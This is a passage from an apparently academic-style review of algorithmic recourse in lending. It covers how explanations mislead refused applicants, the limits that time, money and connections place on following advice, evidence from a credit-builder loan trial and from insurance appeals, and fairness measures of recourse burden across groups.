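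The researchers then used SHAP and LIME to pick four features for each refused applicant. With the logistic regression on the home-equity data, 77.3 per cent of the SHAP explanations and 92.7 per cent of the LIME explanations included no feature that could reverse the decision if changed alone. Part of this was unavoidable, since 59 per cent of these applicants could not have reversed the decision with any single change. SHAP's result on the German data is harder to excuse, because 74.2 per cent of refused applicants had a single change that would work, and SHAP did not identify one for any of them. Restricting SHAP to features that people can change in principle helped, but 65.1 per cent of the explanations still included nothing useful.

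A letter that names a useful feature can still mislead the applicant if it leaves out the amount of change needed. One applicant in the competition data was using 99 per cent of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66 per cent but not at 55 per cent, so they could have been denied for reducing their credit use too far. Another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, could get approval by changing their income only if they earned at least $581 less.

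Cheon and colleagues would list only features that can change the decision on their own, and would give no explanation to people who have no such features. If every feature scores zero, the person may have no recourse or may need to change several features at once, and the scores cannot distinguish the two. A US lender could not stay silent in either case, because the law entitles the applicant to the principal reasons for the refusal. SHAP scores may explain the refusal well, but it is a mistake to read them as advice.

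### Asking the applicant

Rules that apply to everyone leave out most of what determines whether a particular person can act. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) describes a borrower who is refused a loan and gets a software recommendation to cut their monthly expenses. The borrower has recently become seriously ill, and the expenses are medical bills. Nothing in the file shows this, so the lender would have to ask the borrower.

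Budde and colleagues distinguish two kinds of answer. A hard limit is a feature that this person cannot change at all, even if most people can. A soft limit is a change that the person could make but would find harder than others. In their version of the recourse problem, hard limits remove features from the search, while soft limits give each remaining feature a weight, so that the cost of a set of changes becomes:

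cost for person u = sum over features i of (weight of i for u) × (cost of the change to i)

Budde and colleagues would ask applicants what they can change before the software recommends anything. They consider three ways to answer, each more detailed than the last: sorting the features into those the applicant can and cannot change, ranking the changeable ones by difficulty, or giving each a difficulty score. More detail can make answering harder for the applicant. They cite a user study by Koh, Kim and Jo in which ruling out changes, or setting ranges for them, made people less frustrated, while setting priorities among features took more mental effort.

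De Toni and colleagues' program shows the user two to four complete plans, each of which would reverse the decision, and the user picks the one they prefer. From up to ten such choices, the program estimates how difficult each change is for that person. In tests on census income data, the resulting plans had an average difficulty of about 147 on the researchers' scale, against 286 for an otherwise similar method that used population averages. The tests show that the program can recover preferences that fit its own formula for difficulty, but not that ten choices are enough for a real person, because the users and their occasional mistakes were simulated.

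In this approach, the cost of one change can depend on another, which suits the problem of joint changes. In the paper's small numerical example, one change costs 1 and another costs 1.5, but making both in that order costs 3.5 rather than 2.5. This is roughly what happens when a course uses up the evenings that someone needs for overtime. But a high cost does not mark a plan as impossible. The user also has to choose a plan from every set, even if they could not carry out any of them.

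### What the simulations found

In the simulations of loan applicants described earlier, Budde and colleagues used an exact solver, which tried up to 25 values for each of the four changeable features. They compared it with a learned one, a neural network trained to propose changes directly, which took about ten minutes for a job that took the exact solver more than two hours. As the researchers removed changeable features at random, the solvers ran into trouble in different ways:

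| Changeable features | Exact solver: validity | Learned solver: validity | Learned solver: plausible profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.959 | 0.999 | 0.886 |
| 3 | 0.796 | 0.995 | 0.689 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.991 | 0.481 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.836 | 0.258 |

The exact solver recommended nothing when it found no plausible profile. The learned solver nearly always proposed a profile, but more and more of its proposals were unusual.

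Most of the exact solver's fall in validity comes from the plausibility rule. Without the rule, validity was 0.994 with two changeable features and 0.876 with one, although only a quarter of the profiles were then plausible. The average cost with one changeable feature also rose, from 0.077 to 0.135. The figure of 0.22 therefore means that most such people would need an unusual profile to get the loan, for example a very large rise in income with nothing else changed, not that 78 per cent of them could never get it.

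Validity also depends on which features remain changeable. With two changeable features, the exact solver's validity was 0.597 when the researchers made income and loan amount the pair most likely to remain, and 0.467 when they favoured savings and loan duration. In data from real borrowers, where only the learned solver could run, validity fell from 0.88 with four changeable features to 0.753 when the number varied at random.

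Soft limits did much less damage. When simulated applicants only ranked the four features by difficulty, the exact solver's validity stayed at 0.959, because a ranking doesn't remove any options. But the advice included the change the applicant had ranked hardest for 61.4 per cent of applicants when the solver ignored the rankings, and for 44.3 per cent when weights rose steadily with difficulty. The learned solver reduced that figure from 85.2 to 2.9 per cent, but the share of plausible profiles dropped from 0.886 to 0.532.

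A badly designed form could therefore hide the problem. Suppose it lets people rank changes but not rule any out, and an applicant ranks "raise my income" last because they can't do it. The lender would record a successful recommendation while sending advice the applicant can't follow. With the exact solver, this could happen to up to 44 per cent of applicants, and the reported validity would still be 0.959.

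The researchers drew these limits at random from distributions they had chosen, rather than collecting them from real applicants. Real limits probably cluster, since someone who cannot earn more will often be unable to save more. Removing whole features also only approximates a shortage of hours or money. Forms that ask about each feature separately have the same weakness, because an applicant who can study or work overtime, but not both, cannot fill them in accurately. The simulations show that personal limits can greatly reduce recourse, but they do not measure how many refused borrowers have such limits.

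### When groups differ in what they can change

Budde and colleagues also ran a case study on the simulated loan data to test what happens when the limits on what people can change depend on their social group. Each applicant could change only two features. Applicants with a "privileged" profile could usually change their income and savings, while the others could usually change the amount and duration of the loan. The researchers assigned the privileged profile in three ways: at random, to the top quarter of earners, or by race, to 90 per cent of white and 5 per cent of non-white applicants.

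Women already received more demanding and less plausible recommendations when everyone could change all four features. The gap widened even when profiles were random, and widened further when they depended on income, which is correlated with gender in these data. The researchers had assigned race at random, and it affected neither the other features nor who deserved a loan. Yet once race influenced what people could change, non-white applicants received more demanding and less plausible recommendations, and non-white women did worst.

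The researchers introduced this disparity themselves, so it is not evidence about real lending. The exercise does show that an audit would have missed the disparity if it assumed everyone can change the same features. This matters for any attempt to measure the burden of recourse across groups.

### Who decides what counts as possible

Whether software finds recourse for a person depends heavily on who sets the limits on how far each feature can change. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) shows, for one family of models, that a single changeable feature is enough to guarantee everyone recourse if features have no upper or lower bounds, but that some people may have none if features are bounded. A lender could therefore report that all its applicants have recourse by assuming that anyone can multiply their income by ten. Bounds that are too tight can lead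 software to conclude that people have no recourse when they do.

Designers can identify some limits on what a person can change from the description of the data, as Kothari and colleagues did. Where people disagree about other limits, Kothari and colleagues suggest running the audit with only those that everyone accepts. If an applicant has no recourse even then, the disagreement doesn't affect the finding. This works well for challenging a lender's model, but it is little use for advising a person, because the limits that everyone accepts leave out personal circumstances such as a sick parent or irregular shifts.

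The applicant knows about those, but explaining why they cannot earn more may mean telling a lender that has just judged them a poor risk about an illness, a pregnancy or a dependent relative. Budde and colleagues mention privacy as one reason to keep the exchange short, though a short form also leaves more out. Filling in any form is also one more job for the person refused.

Budde and colleagues also assume that people would answer truthfully, because a false answer produces advice that doesn't suit them. That is reasonable as long as the answers affect only the advice. If a government or charity offered extra help to people with the tightest limits, applicants would have a reason to exaggerate theirs, as the researchers acknowledge. If a lender used the answers to judge credit risk, applicants would have a reason to hide limits that the software must take into account. Keeping the answers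 from whoever makes the credit decision would remove that second problem, but only if applicants believed the answers were kept separate.

Honest people can also be wrong about what they can do. Someone who has never taken an evening course may expect it to fit around their job, then find in the second month that it doesn't. So even a complete and truthful form gives the lender only a forecast of what the person can do.

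### When the correct answer is that nothing works

Suppose all this goes well, and the lender learns about the 15 hours and the $300. The software correctly reports that no set of changes the loan applicant can make would reverse the decision. This is better than the old advice, because the applicant doesn't spend $200 a month on a course that cannot get them the loan, and can instead look for another lender or check the file for mistakes. But they still have no way to get the loan from this lender.

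The designer's reply therefore works only for people who have another permitted route to a different decision. Most of those who got impossible advice in the audits by Kothari and colleagues had one, and a better model can find it. For people without such a route, a better model can only show that none exists. The home-equity applicants who turned out to have no recourse had none before the modelling improved either.

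A finding of "no recourse" can also go out of date, because it holds only for one model, one list of limits and one period. For example, the applicant's mother might start looking after the children, which would make the extra shifts financially worthwhile. A lender that sends such a finding should therefore list the limits it relied on, so that the applicant can correct any that are wrong and ask again when one changes.

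## The time, money and connections that following the advice takes

In the earlier example, two loan applicants with the same file got the same letter, and the one with only 15 spare hours a week and $300 a month couldn't follow it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suspect that demanding advice fails the worst-off most. They think disadvantaged people probably need recourse most often and have the least "bandwidth" for it, meaning time, energy, money and social connections. They give no figures on who needs recourse, so most of the evidence has to come from research on household finances and health insurance.

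### What each resource is for

An applicant needs time to train, collect documents and reapply, often more than once. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) compares students who have to raise a test score. Those who can pay for tutoring and several attempts may find this easy, while poorer students often lack the money and free time. Advice to stay in a job longer is also harder to follow for people in precarious work than for those in secure posts, because they may have little say in how long the job lasts.

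People can free up time by paying for help, but help is expensive. The Federal Reserve's annual survey, *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), found that most US families who paid for both childcare and housing in 2025 spent at least half as much on childcare as on housing. A parent who needs ten hours a week for a course may therefore have to pay much more than the course fee.

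Money is a problem partly because people have to spend it before they see the benefit. They pay the fee before they earn the better wage, and repay debts before they get the cheaper loan. Someone who can't pay for the first month can't make even a change that would pay for itself within two years, and this person has just been refused the loan that might have covered the gap. Budde and colleagues point out that some people can raise their savings by selling possessions, while others can do it only by earning more. In the Federal Reserve survey, 59 per cent of adults with family incomes of $100,000 or more said they always or often had money left at the end of the month, compared with 19 per cent of those with less than $25,000. Some payments also don't change the feature they are meant to improve. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention Americans whose student loans carry such high interest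 that they may never pay them down.

Connections differ from time and money because somebody else has to agree to help. The researchers who audited the German credit data assumed that every applicant could find a guarantor, a person who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't. But the person they ask may refuse, and a guarantor is useful only if they have money. Friends can also recommend an applicant for a job, or warn them that a course is a waste of money.

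Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that well-connected people already have recourse. They can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket, use private contacts to get a child into a prestigious university on a sham athletic scholarship, or call in favours to get a job, all without improving any of the features the decisions are based on.

Some people with little money get help from friends and family. Among adults who had struggled with bills in the month before the Federal Reserve survey, 27 per cent of those who couldn't cover a $500 emergency from savings had borrowed or received money from friends or relatives, compared with 11 per cent of those who could. But this was help with overdue bills, which is different from acting as a guarantor or introducing someone to an employer.

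Finally, the applicant has to manage the plan, which means enrolling on time, keeping shifts from clashing with classes, making each payment on the right day and reapplying before the offer expires. Someone with a comfortable bank balance can automate the payments, but someone with $40 in the account has to check that their wages have arrived first.

In a 2013 book on scarcity, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir set out the well-known theory that being short of money also makes people worse at this kind of management. Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022) note in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* that the theory doesn't clearly predict how missed payments will change. People under financial pressure might miss more of them because they have less attention to spare, or fewer because they concentrate so hard on the pressing problem. A designer therefore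 shouldn't assume that poor applicants will manage a plan badly. Whether or not the theory is right, the plan takes more managing when there is no money to absorb a mistake.

### When a small shock undoes the plan

Social scientists use the word "precarity" for a life in which a small shock can make someone lose their job, home or health care. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's examples are a chronic illness, an unexpected bill and a parking ticket. The effects can last much longer than the shock. In the New Jersey study of suspended driving licences, 88 per cent of those who lost a job and found another said their income had fallen. Worry can also make things worse, as when someone under stress snaps at their boss and gets fired.

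Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cited a survey in which 46 per cent of US adults could not have met a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. This had improved somewhat by October 2025, when 63 per cent told the Federal Reserve that they would pay such a bill with cash, savings or a credit card that they would clear at the next statement. The other 37 per cent would not, including 12 per cent who could not pay it at all. Some people with savings prefer to keep them and borrow instead, so the 37 per cent figure slightly overstates the problem. Asked what they could pay from savings alone, 70 per cent of respondents said at least $500, but 18 per cent could not pay even $100.

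Of the adults in the survey, 59 per cent had also faced at least one unexpected bill in the past year that they considered major. The most common was for repairing or replacing a vehicle, at a median cost of $1,000 to $1,999. For the applicant with $300 a month to spare, a bill of that size would use up three to seven months of the money meant for the plan.

The share was lower, 47 per cent, among adults with family incomes under $25,000, perhaps because fewer of them have a house or car to repair. Even so, a plan with no room for a major bill would go wrong for nearly half of them within a year. If one year's bills were independent of the next year's, only 0.53 × 0.53, or about 28 per cent, would get through two years without a major bill. The true share is probably higher, since old cars tend to keep breaking down, but the risk clearly grows with the length of the plan.

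Following the advice can also make a person less financially secure. An applicant who puts $250 of their spare $300 a month into repaying debt has only $50 left for emergencies. Their file improves, but until they get the loan they are less able to pay for a car repair, even though recourse was supposed to help people recover from such shocks.

### The same resource, different results

Two people can get very different results from the same amount of time or money, so counting hours and dollars doesn't settle what a person can do. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, address this with the capability approach, a way of assessing people's lives that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen first developed. They argue that the purpose of recourse is to recommend something a person can use, which is different from explaining a decision, and that a good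 recommendation is one the person has the real freedom to carry out.

The approach has three main terms. Functionings are the things people do and are, such as cycling or being healthy. Capabilities are the real opportunities to achieve functionings, so someone who always takes the bus may still have the capability to cycle. Conversion factors determine how much a person can get out of a resource. They may be personal (such as a disability), social (such as discrimination) or environmental (such as the climate). A person with depression, for example, needs more resources than someone without it to reach the same level of motivation.

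Suppose two students each need 300 more points on an admission test and have 60 hours to study. One has a tutor and a quiet room, and gains 5 points an hour. The other studies at a kitchen table with younger siblings around, and gains 2. After 60 hours, the first has gained all 300 points and the second has gained 120. At the same rate, the second student would need 150 hours in total to gain 300 points. A cost function that counts only the points needed or the hours available would treat the two students alike.

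Sullivan and Verreault-Julien make this criticism of percentile costs and any others that depend only on how common each value is in the population. They recommend offering people several options that differ in how long they take and how much they require. Someone might be able to do more once their children are older, for instance, and could choose a slower option if the lender offered one. The list has to be short, though, because too many options can make it harder to act on any of them.

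The approach also treats a person's freedom as a set of combinations. Using resources to gain one capability may reduce another, as when the effort of getting an education damages someone's health. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien note that some people could become a scientist or a rock musician, but not always both. A list of separate abilities would include both careers without showing that a person may have to choose between them. For the loan applicant with 15 hours and $300, the capability set is the five combinations of changes they can manage.

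Some limits would be hard to detect by counting a person's resources. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien describe a woman who doesn't regard further study as an option because her community would frown on it. She may have the time and money, and a causal model would show that she could enrol.

The approach gives lenders clearer guidance on what to find out than on how to find it out. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien suggest borrowing indicators from other fields, such as the income, education and life expectancy used to compare countries' development. They infer that people who score well on these are more likely to be able to follow a recommendation. This fits the worry about bandwidth, but it rests on general indicators rather than measurements of refused applicants. The indicators are also a crude guide to any one person, since people with the same income can have very different conversion factors.

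### A trial of some common credit advice

Financial advice websites and many US credit unions promote credit-builder loans to people with poor or short credit records. The lender puts the money in a locked account and releases it as the borrower pays, rather than handing it over at the start as with an ordinary loan. Burke and colleagues studied a $600 loan from a credit union in St. Louis. The borrower paid about $54 a month for a year, and the credit union released $50 immediately after each payment, so the loan cost about $4 a month as long as the borrower had $54 on each due date. Credit bureaus recorded the payments as they would for any instalment loan.

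The researchers recruited 1,531 members who were interested in the loan and randomly divided them into two groups. The credit union encouraged the 789 members of the first group to open a loan immediately. It told the 742 in the second that they first had to complete about 50 minutes of free online financial education. Staff often waived this requirement, and only two people finished the course. Within 18 months, 30 per cent of the first group had taken the loan, against 12 per cent of the second. The researchers compared the two groups' credit records to estimate the effect of easier access to the loan.

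The average effect on credit scores was almost zero, because gains for some people offset losses for others. After six months, easier access to the loan had raised scores by about 15 points in the third of the sample with the least existing instalment borrowing and lowered them by about 17 points in the third with the most. After a year, the gain was 13 points and the loss was 15. These averages include the many people who never took the loan, so the effect on those who took it because of the easier access must have been several times larger. Burke and colleagues estimate that such people in the third with the least instalment borrowing gained roughly 70 to 80 points.

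The people with the most existing borrowing also fell behind on more payments, mostly on loans they already had. Many could open the new loan or keep up with the old ones, but not both, even though the new loan cost only $4 a month after the refund. At the start, 64 per cent of the whole sample had less than $54 in their accounts at the credit union, though some may have had money elsewhere. Burke and colleagues think the most likely explanations are that people paid too little attention to future cash shortages or were too confident that they could make the payments.

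The trial has limits as evidence about recourse. It took place at one credit union, among people who had shown an interest in the loan, and nobody promised them a particular decision for reaching a particular score. The researchers found the split by examining many characteristics, although it remained after they corrected for the number of tests. They found no evidence of differing effects at 18 months. Still, the trial was a randomised test of a step that an adviser might well recommend, and the step set back the people who already had the most instalment debt.

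Burke and colleagues found that easier access to the loan had no effect on average. Yet among people who could open the loan immediately, the scores of those who took it improved by about 11 points more than the scores of those who didn't. They conclude that the loan attracted people whose credit was already improving. A lender that counts how many people succeed after following a flipset could likewise credit its advice for improvement that was already under way.

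### How often people use a remedy they already have

US health insurance provides much larger numbers on the related question of how many people contest a refusal when they have the right to. Such an appeal demands less of people than recourse does.

Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual health plans, denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these, or about 0.3 per cent, and insurers upheld 66 per cent of the appealed denials, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The appeal rate is low partly because many patients had no reason to appeal: the count of denials includes duplicate claims and claims for treatment that the insurer later paid for under a new claim.

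Surveys give much higher figures. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, which drew on 4,589 working-age adults with private insurance, about half of those who reported a denial for themselves or a relative said they had challenged it. People are more likely to remember a refusal that mattered, and the survey covered only care that a doctor had recommended. Those who didn't appeal often thought it would make no difference, doubted they had the right to appeal, or didn't know whom to contact.

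Waiting for an answer can be costly too. More than 60 per cent of people who had challenged a denied claim and received a decision said it took at least a month. In focus groups, some patients said their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors while they waited, and they feared for their credit scores. One man in his thirties, whom the Commonwealth Fund calls Oscar, said he paid for his lab tests himself because he was very busy and didn't know how the bill might affect his credit.

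Income seems to affect whether people appeal. In *Rationing by Inconvenience*, a survey of 1,340 US adults with 110 additional interviews, less affluent people were significantly less likely to appeal. Michal Horný and colleagues found a similar pattern in the records of 51,299 denied claims made between 2017 and 2019. Challenges were less common and less successful for patients with household incomes below $50,000, according to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*. Horný suspects that these patients can't spend hours on the phone, and wants insurers to accept challenges through an online form at any time of day.

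However, the records don't show whether the patient or the doctor's office made the challenge. Poorer patients often go to clinics with fewer resources, so part of the gap may come from the clinics. Those patients would still be at a disadvantage, but more because they lack well-placed help than because they lack free time.

Disadvantaged people may also face refusals more often, and the evidence on preventive care supports this. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* reports a denial rate of 2.11 per cent for households with incomes under $30,000 and 1.02 per cent for those with $100,000 or more. But a researcher interviewed in the Center for Health Journalism's *Health insurers deny care across the board* expected to find the same pattern in a survey and didn't. The researcher's explanation was that wealthy people get more care, including more low-value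 care, and so run into more denials. Both results could be correct, because people who make many claims can receive more denials even if insurers refuse a smaller share of their claims.

The research on appeals is only indirect evidence about recourse. It suggests that people with less money are less likely to use a remedy that takes hours, and one that takes a year of overtime and repayments is probably even harder for them. But someone who gives up on a disputed lab bill might work much harder to get a car loan, so we can't use appeal rates to predict how many people would follow a flipset.

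### Whether people with few resources need more guidance

One could argue, on the contrary, that people who are short of time and money need advice the most. For an applicant with 15 free hours a week, a useless course that takes ten of them is a serious loss. Wealthier people can pay an adviser or ask a friend in banking, so a lender that withheld its recommendations would leave poorer applicants further behind.

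Sullivan and Verreault-Julien argue that when a lender withholds advice that looks too burdensome, it assumes it knows what the applicant can do, and usually it doesn't. People may also come to believe that something is beyond them when it isn't. The letter that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose avoids part of this problem because it still describes the changes, but telling applicants that the changes are probably too onerous could discourage some who could have made them.

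Research on medical bills supports this objection. *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills* (Duffy, Frasco and Trish, 2024) reports that one in five people in a representative US sample had received a bill they disagreed with or couldn't afford. Of these, 61 per cent contacted the billing office, and most who did got financial relief, a correction or at least a better understanding of the bill. People with less education, lower financial literacy or no insurance were less likely to contact the office. In *Rationing by Inconvenience*, patients who underestimated how often appeals succeed were less likely to appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40 per cent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or independent medical expert.

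Some of these people would probably benefit from being told to call, but how much is uncertain, because those who called may have had stronger cases or more confidence than those who didn't. Horný's team found no link between education and contesting a denied claim, which suggests that knowledge is not the only obstacle. Knowing to call is also not always enough. A woman in her forties, whom the Commonwealth Fund report calls Sally, phoned before an ultrasound and was told that her insurance would cover it. The insurer refused to pay, and when she tried to appeal, she was transferred between staff and her voicemails went unanswered.

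Guidance also takes time to absorb. When the credit union in the St. Louis trial asked people to complete 50 minutes of free financial education, take-up fell from 30 to 12 per cent, and hardly anyone started the course. A long questionnaire about an applicant's circumstances, or a compulsory session with an adviser, might also put people off.

Guidance is therefore most likely to help people with few resources when it saves them effort. Burke and colleagues suggest that lenders could check whether someone already has instalment debt and, if so, discourage them from taking a credit-builder loan. The lender could check the credit file without asking the borrower to fill in anything. Borrowers who took the advice would avoid the damage seen in the trial, though they would still need money to repay their existing loans.

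## Measuring who has to do more

To compare how hard recourse is for different groups, researchers usually measure how far each rejected applicant's profile is from the nearest one the model would accept, then average these distances for each group. If the averages match, they count recourse as fair. The calculation needs only the model and the applicants' files, but those files contain little information about the free time, spare money and help from relatives that people need to follow the advice.

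### Equal distances, unequal effort

Ustun and colleagues made an early comparison of recourse for men and women, using the German credit data. They trained a model without gender, so a man and a woman with identical files got identical decisions. Among refused applicants whom the model rated about equally risky, the effort needed to get approved could still differ between men and women. Two people can be equally far below the approval threshold for different reasons, and one reason may be easier to fix than the other.

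In 2019 Vivek Gupta and colleagues, including Venkatasubramanian, proposed training models so that refused people's average distance from acceptance is the same in every group. According to *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), this was the first fairness measure based on recourse rather than on predictions.

Two groups can be the same distance from approval and still need very different amounts of effort to reach it. Suppose refused applicants in both groups are all 10 points short, and a 60-hour course that costs $500 would earn them those points. Members of group A pay the fee from savings, and relatives look after their children. Members of group B put the fee on a credit card at 24 per cent a year, repay it over 12 months, and pay $15 an hour for childcare.

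| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 10 points | 10 points |
| Course fee | $500 | $500 |
| Interest | $0 | $67 |
| Childcare | $0 | $900 |
| Total paid | $500 | $1,467 |

An audit of distances would find no difference between the groups, although one pays almost three times as much as the other.

Distance also leaves out the further effects of a change, which can differ between groups. The loan applicant in an earlier example needed a raise of only $10,000, because 30 per cent of it would go into savings, which the lender also counted. If members of another group can save only 10 per cent, because their rent is higher, they need a raise of about $16,700. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* therefore uses a causal model to measure the burden of the required actions, instead of measuring the distance between profiles.

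Forcing distances to be equal can also go wrong. When Bell and colleagues simulated the method from Gupta's team, the boundary between acceptance and refusal drifted. In one experiment it reversed completely, so people had to make their profiles worse to get accepted.

### Whose costs the software uses

A designer could replace distance with an estimate of how hard each change is for people. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano warn that if this estimate, called a cost function, is based on the average or typical person, it will favour the majority. Suppose that for 90 applicants, overtime has a difficulty of 2 and a course has a difficulty of 4, while for 10 applicants with caring duties, overtime is a 10 and the course is a 5. The average difficulty is 2.8 for overtime and 4.1 for the course, so the software recommends overtime to everyone, even though it is twice as hard as the course for the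 applicants with caring duties.

De Toni and colleagues see a similar risk in their own program, which starts with an assumption about how hard each change is for the user and corrects it as the user chooses between plans. If that assumption lacks information about a sensitive group, the advice may suit that group less well. They also warn that a method can meet its technical goals and still always give some groups harder plans, a problem they think almost all recourse methods share.

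Even with accurate costs, the goal that the software pursues can put a group at a disadvantage. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, considers a lender that can accept only a fixed share of applicants and has to choose whom to advise. The method minimises:

average cost − λ × share of refused applicants who are later accepted

λ is how much cost the lender will tolerate per acceptance. Anyone who can't reach the original pass mark within a common budget gets no recommendation, and one version of the method can leave out others too. If λ is 5 and the pass mark doesn't change, advising someone improves the total if their successful changes would cost 4, but makes it worse if they would cost 6. If the same hours and dollars are a greater burden in group B, more of its members will have costs above λ, and the software will leave them without advice even though it has measured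 their costs correctly.

### Allowing for unequal starting points

Equality of opportunity, in its simplest form, requires the same rule for everyone. Substantive equality of opportunity also depends on whether people had a fair chance to build the qualifications that the rule rewards. Bell and colleagues use a version that draws on the economist John Roemer, who groups people into "types" that share the same unchosen circumstances. Those circumstances affect how hard people try, so Roemer compares each person only with others of the same type.

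Bell and colleagues give the example of two students, Anne and Dawn, who apply to a school's gifted programme. The school refuses both and tells them to improve their maths scores. Anne starts just below the cut-off and Dawn well below it, probably because of differences in their social and economic backgrounds. Both improve a lot, and Anne gets in at her next attempt. Dawn applies three more times, with a much better score each time, but still doesn't get in.

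To measure this kind of disparity, Bell and colleagues look at people who were refused at first and accepted later. "Effort-to-recourse" is the average total change per person over all their attempts. "Time-to-recourse" is the average number of rounds between first refusal and acceptance. They compare two groups by taking the ratio of their effort and the difference in their time.

They then simulated 1,000 applicants over 20 rounds, with 100 places and 100 new applicants in each round, and averaged the results of 100 runs. Strong applicants had similar scores in both groups, but the weaker applicants in the disadvantaged group started up to three standard deviations behind those in the other group. Acceptance rates were close to equal throughout, so a standard fairness check would not have detected a problem.

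| Disadvantaged group's expected improvement per round | Starting gap (standard deviations) | Effort ratio | Extra rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the other group's | 0 | 1.001 | −0.043 |
| Same | 3 | 1.640 | 1.573 |
| Half | 3 | 1.429 | 2.532 |
| Double | 3 | 1.605 | −0.168 |

When the starting gap was largest and both groups improved by the same amount each round, disadvantaged applicants made 64 per cent more effort per success than the other group and waited about a round and a half longer. They had to improve twice as fast to succeed about as quickly.

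The third row shows a weakness in the effort measure. When disadvantaged applicants improved half as fast, they waited longer, but the effort ratio fell from 1.640 to 1.429, as if recourse had become fairer. The ratio fell because "effort" here means the improvement in a person's score. By this measure, the two students in the earlier example, who needed 60 and 150 hours to gain the same 300 points, made equal effort. A group that improves slowly because its members have little free time will therefore seem to make less effort. The time measure captures the delay, but it doesn't distinguish a shortage of hours from a low starting score.

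Bell and colleagues suggest filling the places with the top scorers from each group, in proportion to the group's size. When the starting gap was largest and the groups improved equally, this cut the effort ratio from 1.640 to 1.207 and almost eliminated the difference in waiting time. A rival method, which retrains the model on examples of successful changes, cut the effort ratio about as much but increased the difference in waiting time from 1.573 to 2.477 rounds. But when disadvantaged applicants improved twice as fast as the others, proportional selection raised the effort ratio slightly, from 1.605 to 1.672.

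Rewarding effort also means accepting some people with lower scores, and Bell and colleagues leave the drawbacks of that for later work. The drawbacks probably depend on what people are applying for. A school can admit Dawn and teach her the maths she missed, but a lender that approves someone who can't afford the repayments may leave them worse off than a refusal would have.

### Counting the people who never needed recourse

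Most measures of recourse cost, including those by Bell and colleagues, cover only people the model has refused. In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Ainhize Barrainkua and colleagues object that this ignores how often each group needs recourse. Suppose a model refuses 100 people in one group and 1,000 in another group of the same size, and the average cost of recourse is 0.1 in both. The groups would be equal by a standard measure, although ten times as many people in the second group need recourse.

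They therefore multiply the average cost by the chance of refusal:

expected cost for a group = average cost among those refused × (1 − acceptance rate)

If each group has 2,000 members, the expected cost is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 for the first and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the second.

Their main measure, social burden, comes from earlier work by Smitha Milli and colleagues. It counts only people who deserved a favourable decision, such as applicants who would have repaid the loan:

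social burden for a group = average cost among qualified people refused × share of qualified people refused

Qualified borrowers whom the model rejects have to change their lives only because it is wrong about them. Correcting their files wouldn't help if every entry is accurate. The ideal social burden on them is zero, but requiring some effort from unqualified applicants may be reasonable.

Barrainkua and colleagues also advise against looking only at the gap between groups, since a lender can close a gap by making recourse harder for the better-off group. They look at the burden on the worst-off group as well. Their training method, MISOB, gives each person in the training data this weight:

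weight = 1 + α × N × (person's burden ÷ total burden)

N is the number of people, and α sets how strongly burden affects a person's weight. With α = 0.3, a person with no burden has a weight of 1, someone with the average burden has 1.3, and someone with ten times the average has 4. Training therefore penalizes wrongful refusals most heavily for the people with the highest burden. It doesn't require data on anyone's race or sex.

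The researchers tested MISOB on Adult, a dataset of US census records, with three recourse methods. With the Growing Spheres method, the burden on the worst-off racial group fell from 4.56 to 3.01, and the lowest acceptance rate for qualified people in any group rose from 27 to 52 per cent. Overall accuracy didn't fall. The gap in burden between racial groups grew from 0.03 to 0.85, because the burden fell for every group but by different amounts. A regulator who looked only at the gap would have preferred the original model, even though every group had a higher burden under it.

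A rival method, which adjusts decisions so that qualified people in each group have the same chance of acceptance, has the opposite problem. When the researchers applied it to men and women, the difference in that chance fell to 0.00, but only because the method accepted almost nobody, so the chance itself also fell to 0.00. The average burden on the worse-off sex rose from 4.73 to 24.46, though the burden varied widely between runs.

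Social burden improves on comparing average costs, but it leaves out two things that matter for people with few resources. It doesn't count anyone who would have defaulted, however hard the advice is to follow, and the poorest applicants may often be in this position. It also still measures cost as the straight-line distance between two profiles. It shows which group bears more of that distance, but it would treat groups A and B in the childcare example as equally burdened if the model wrongly refused the same share of each. Barrainkua and colleagues say they want to explore more realistic costs.

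### Whether fair decisions bring fair recourse

If fair decisions guaranteed fair recourse, lenders would need no separate measure of it. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested this on five datasets, four about credit plus Adult. They used three types of model and three ways of searching for recourse, with up to 50 refused people per group in each combination, for 3,357 recommendations in total. For each measure of recourse, they recorded how much more the disadvantaged group had to do:

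disparity = max(0, disadvantaged group's average − advantaged group's average)

They then applied three common methods for making predictions fairer. One, reweighting, gives training examples different weights to balance the groups. Among people in a home-equity dataset who deserved acceptance, it brought the ratio between the two groups' chances of being accepted from 1.331 to exactly 1. But across the experiments, reweighting raised the average disparity in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0121, and a second method, which balances the groups' numbers in the training data, raised it to 0.0125.

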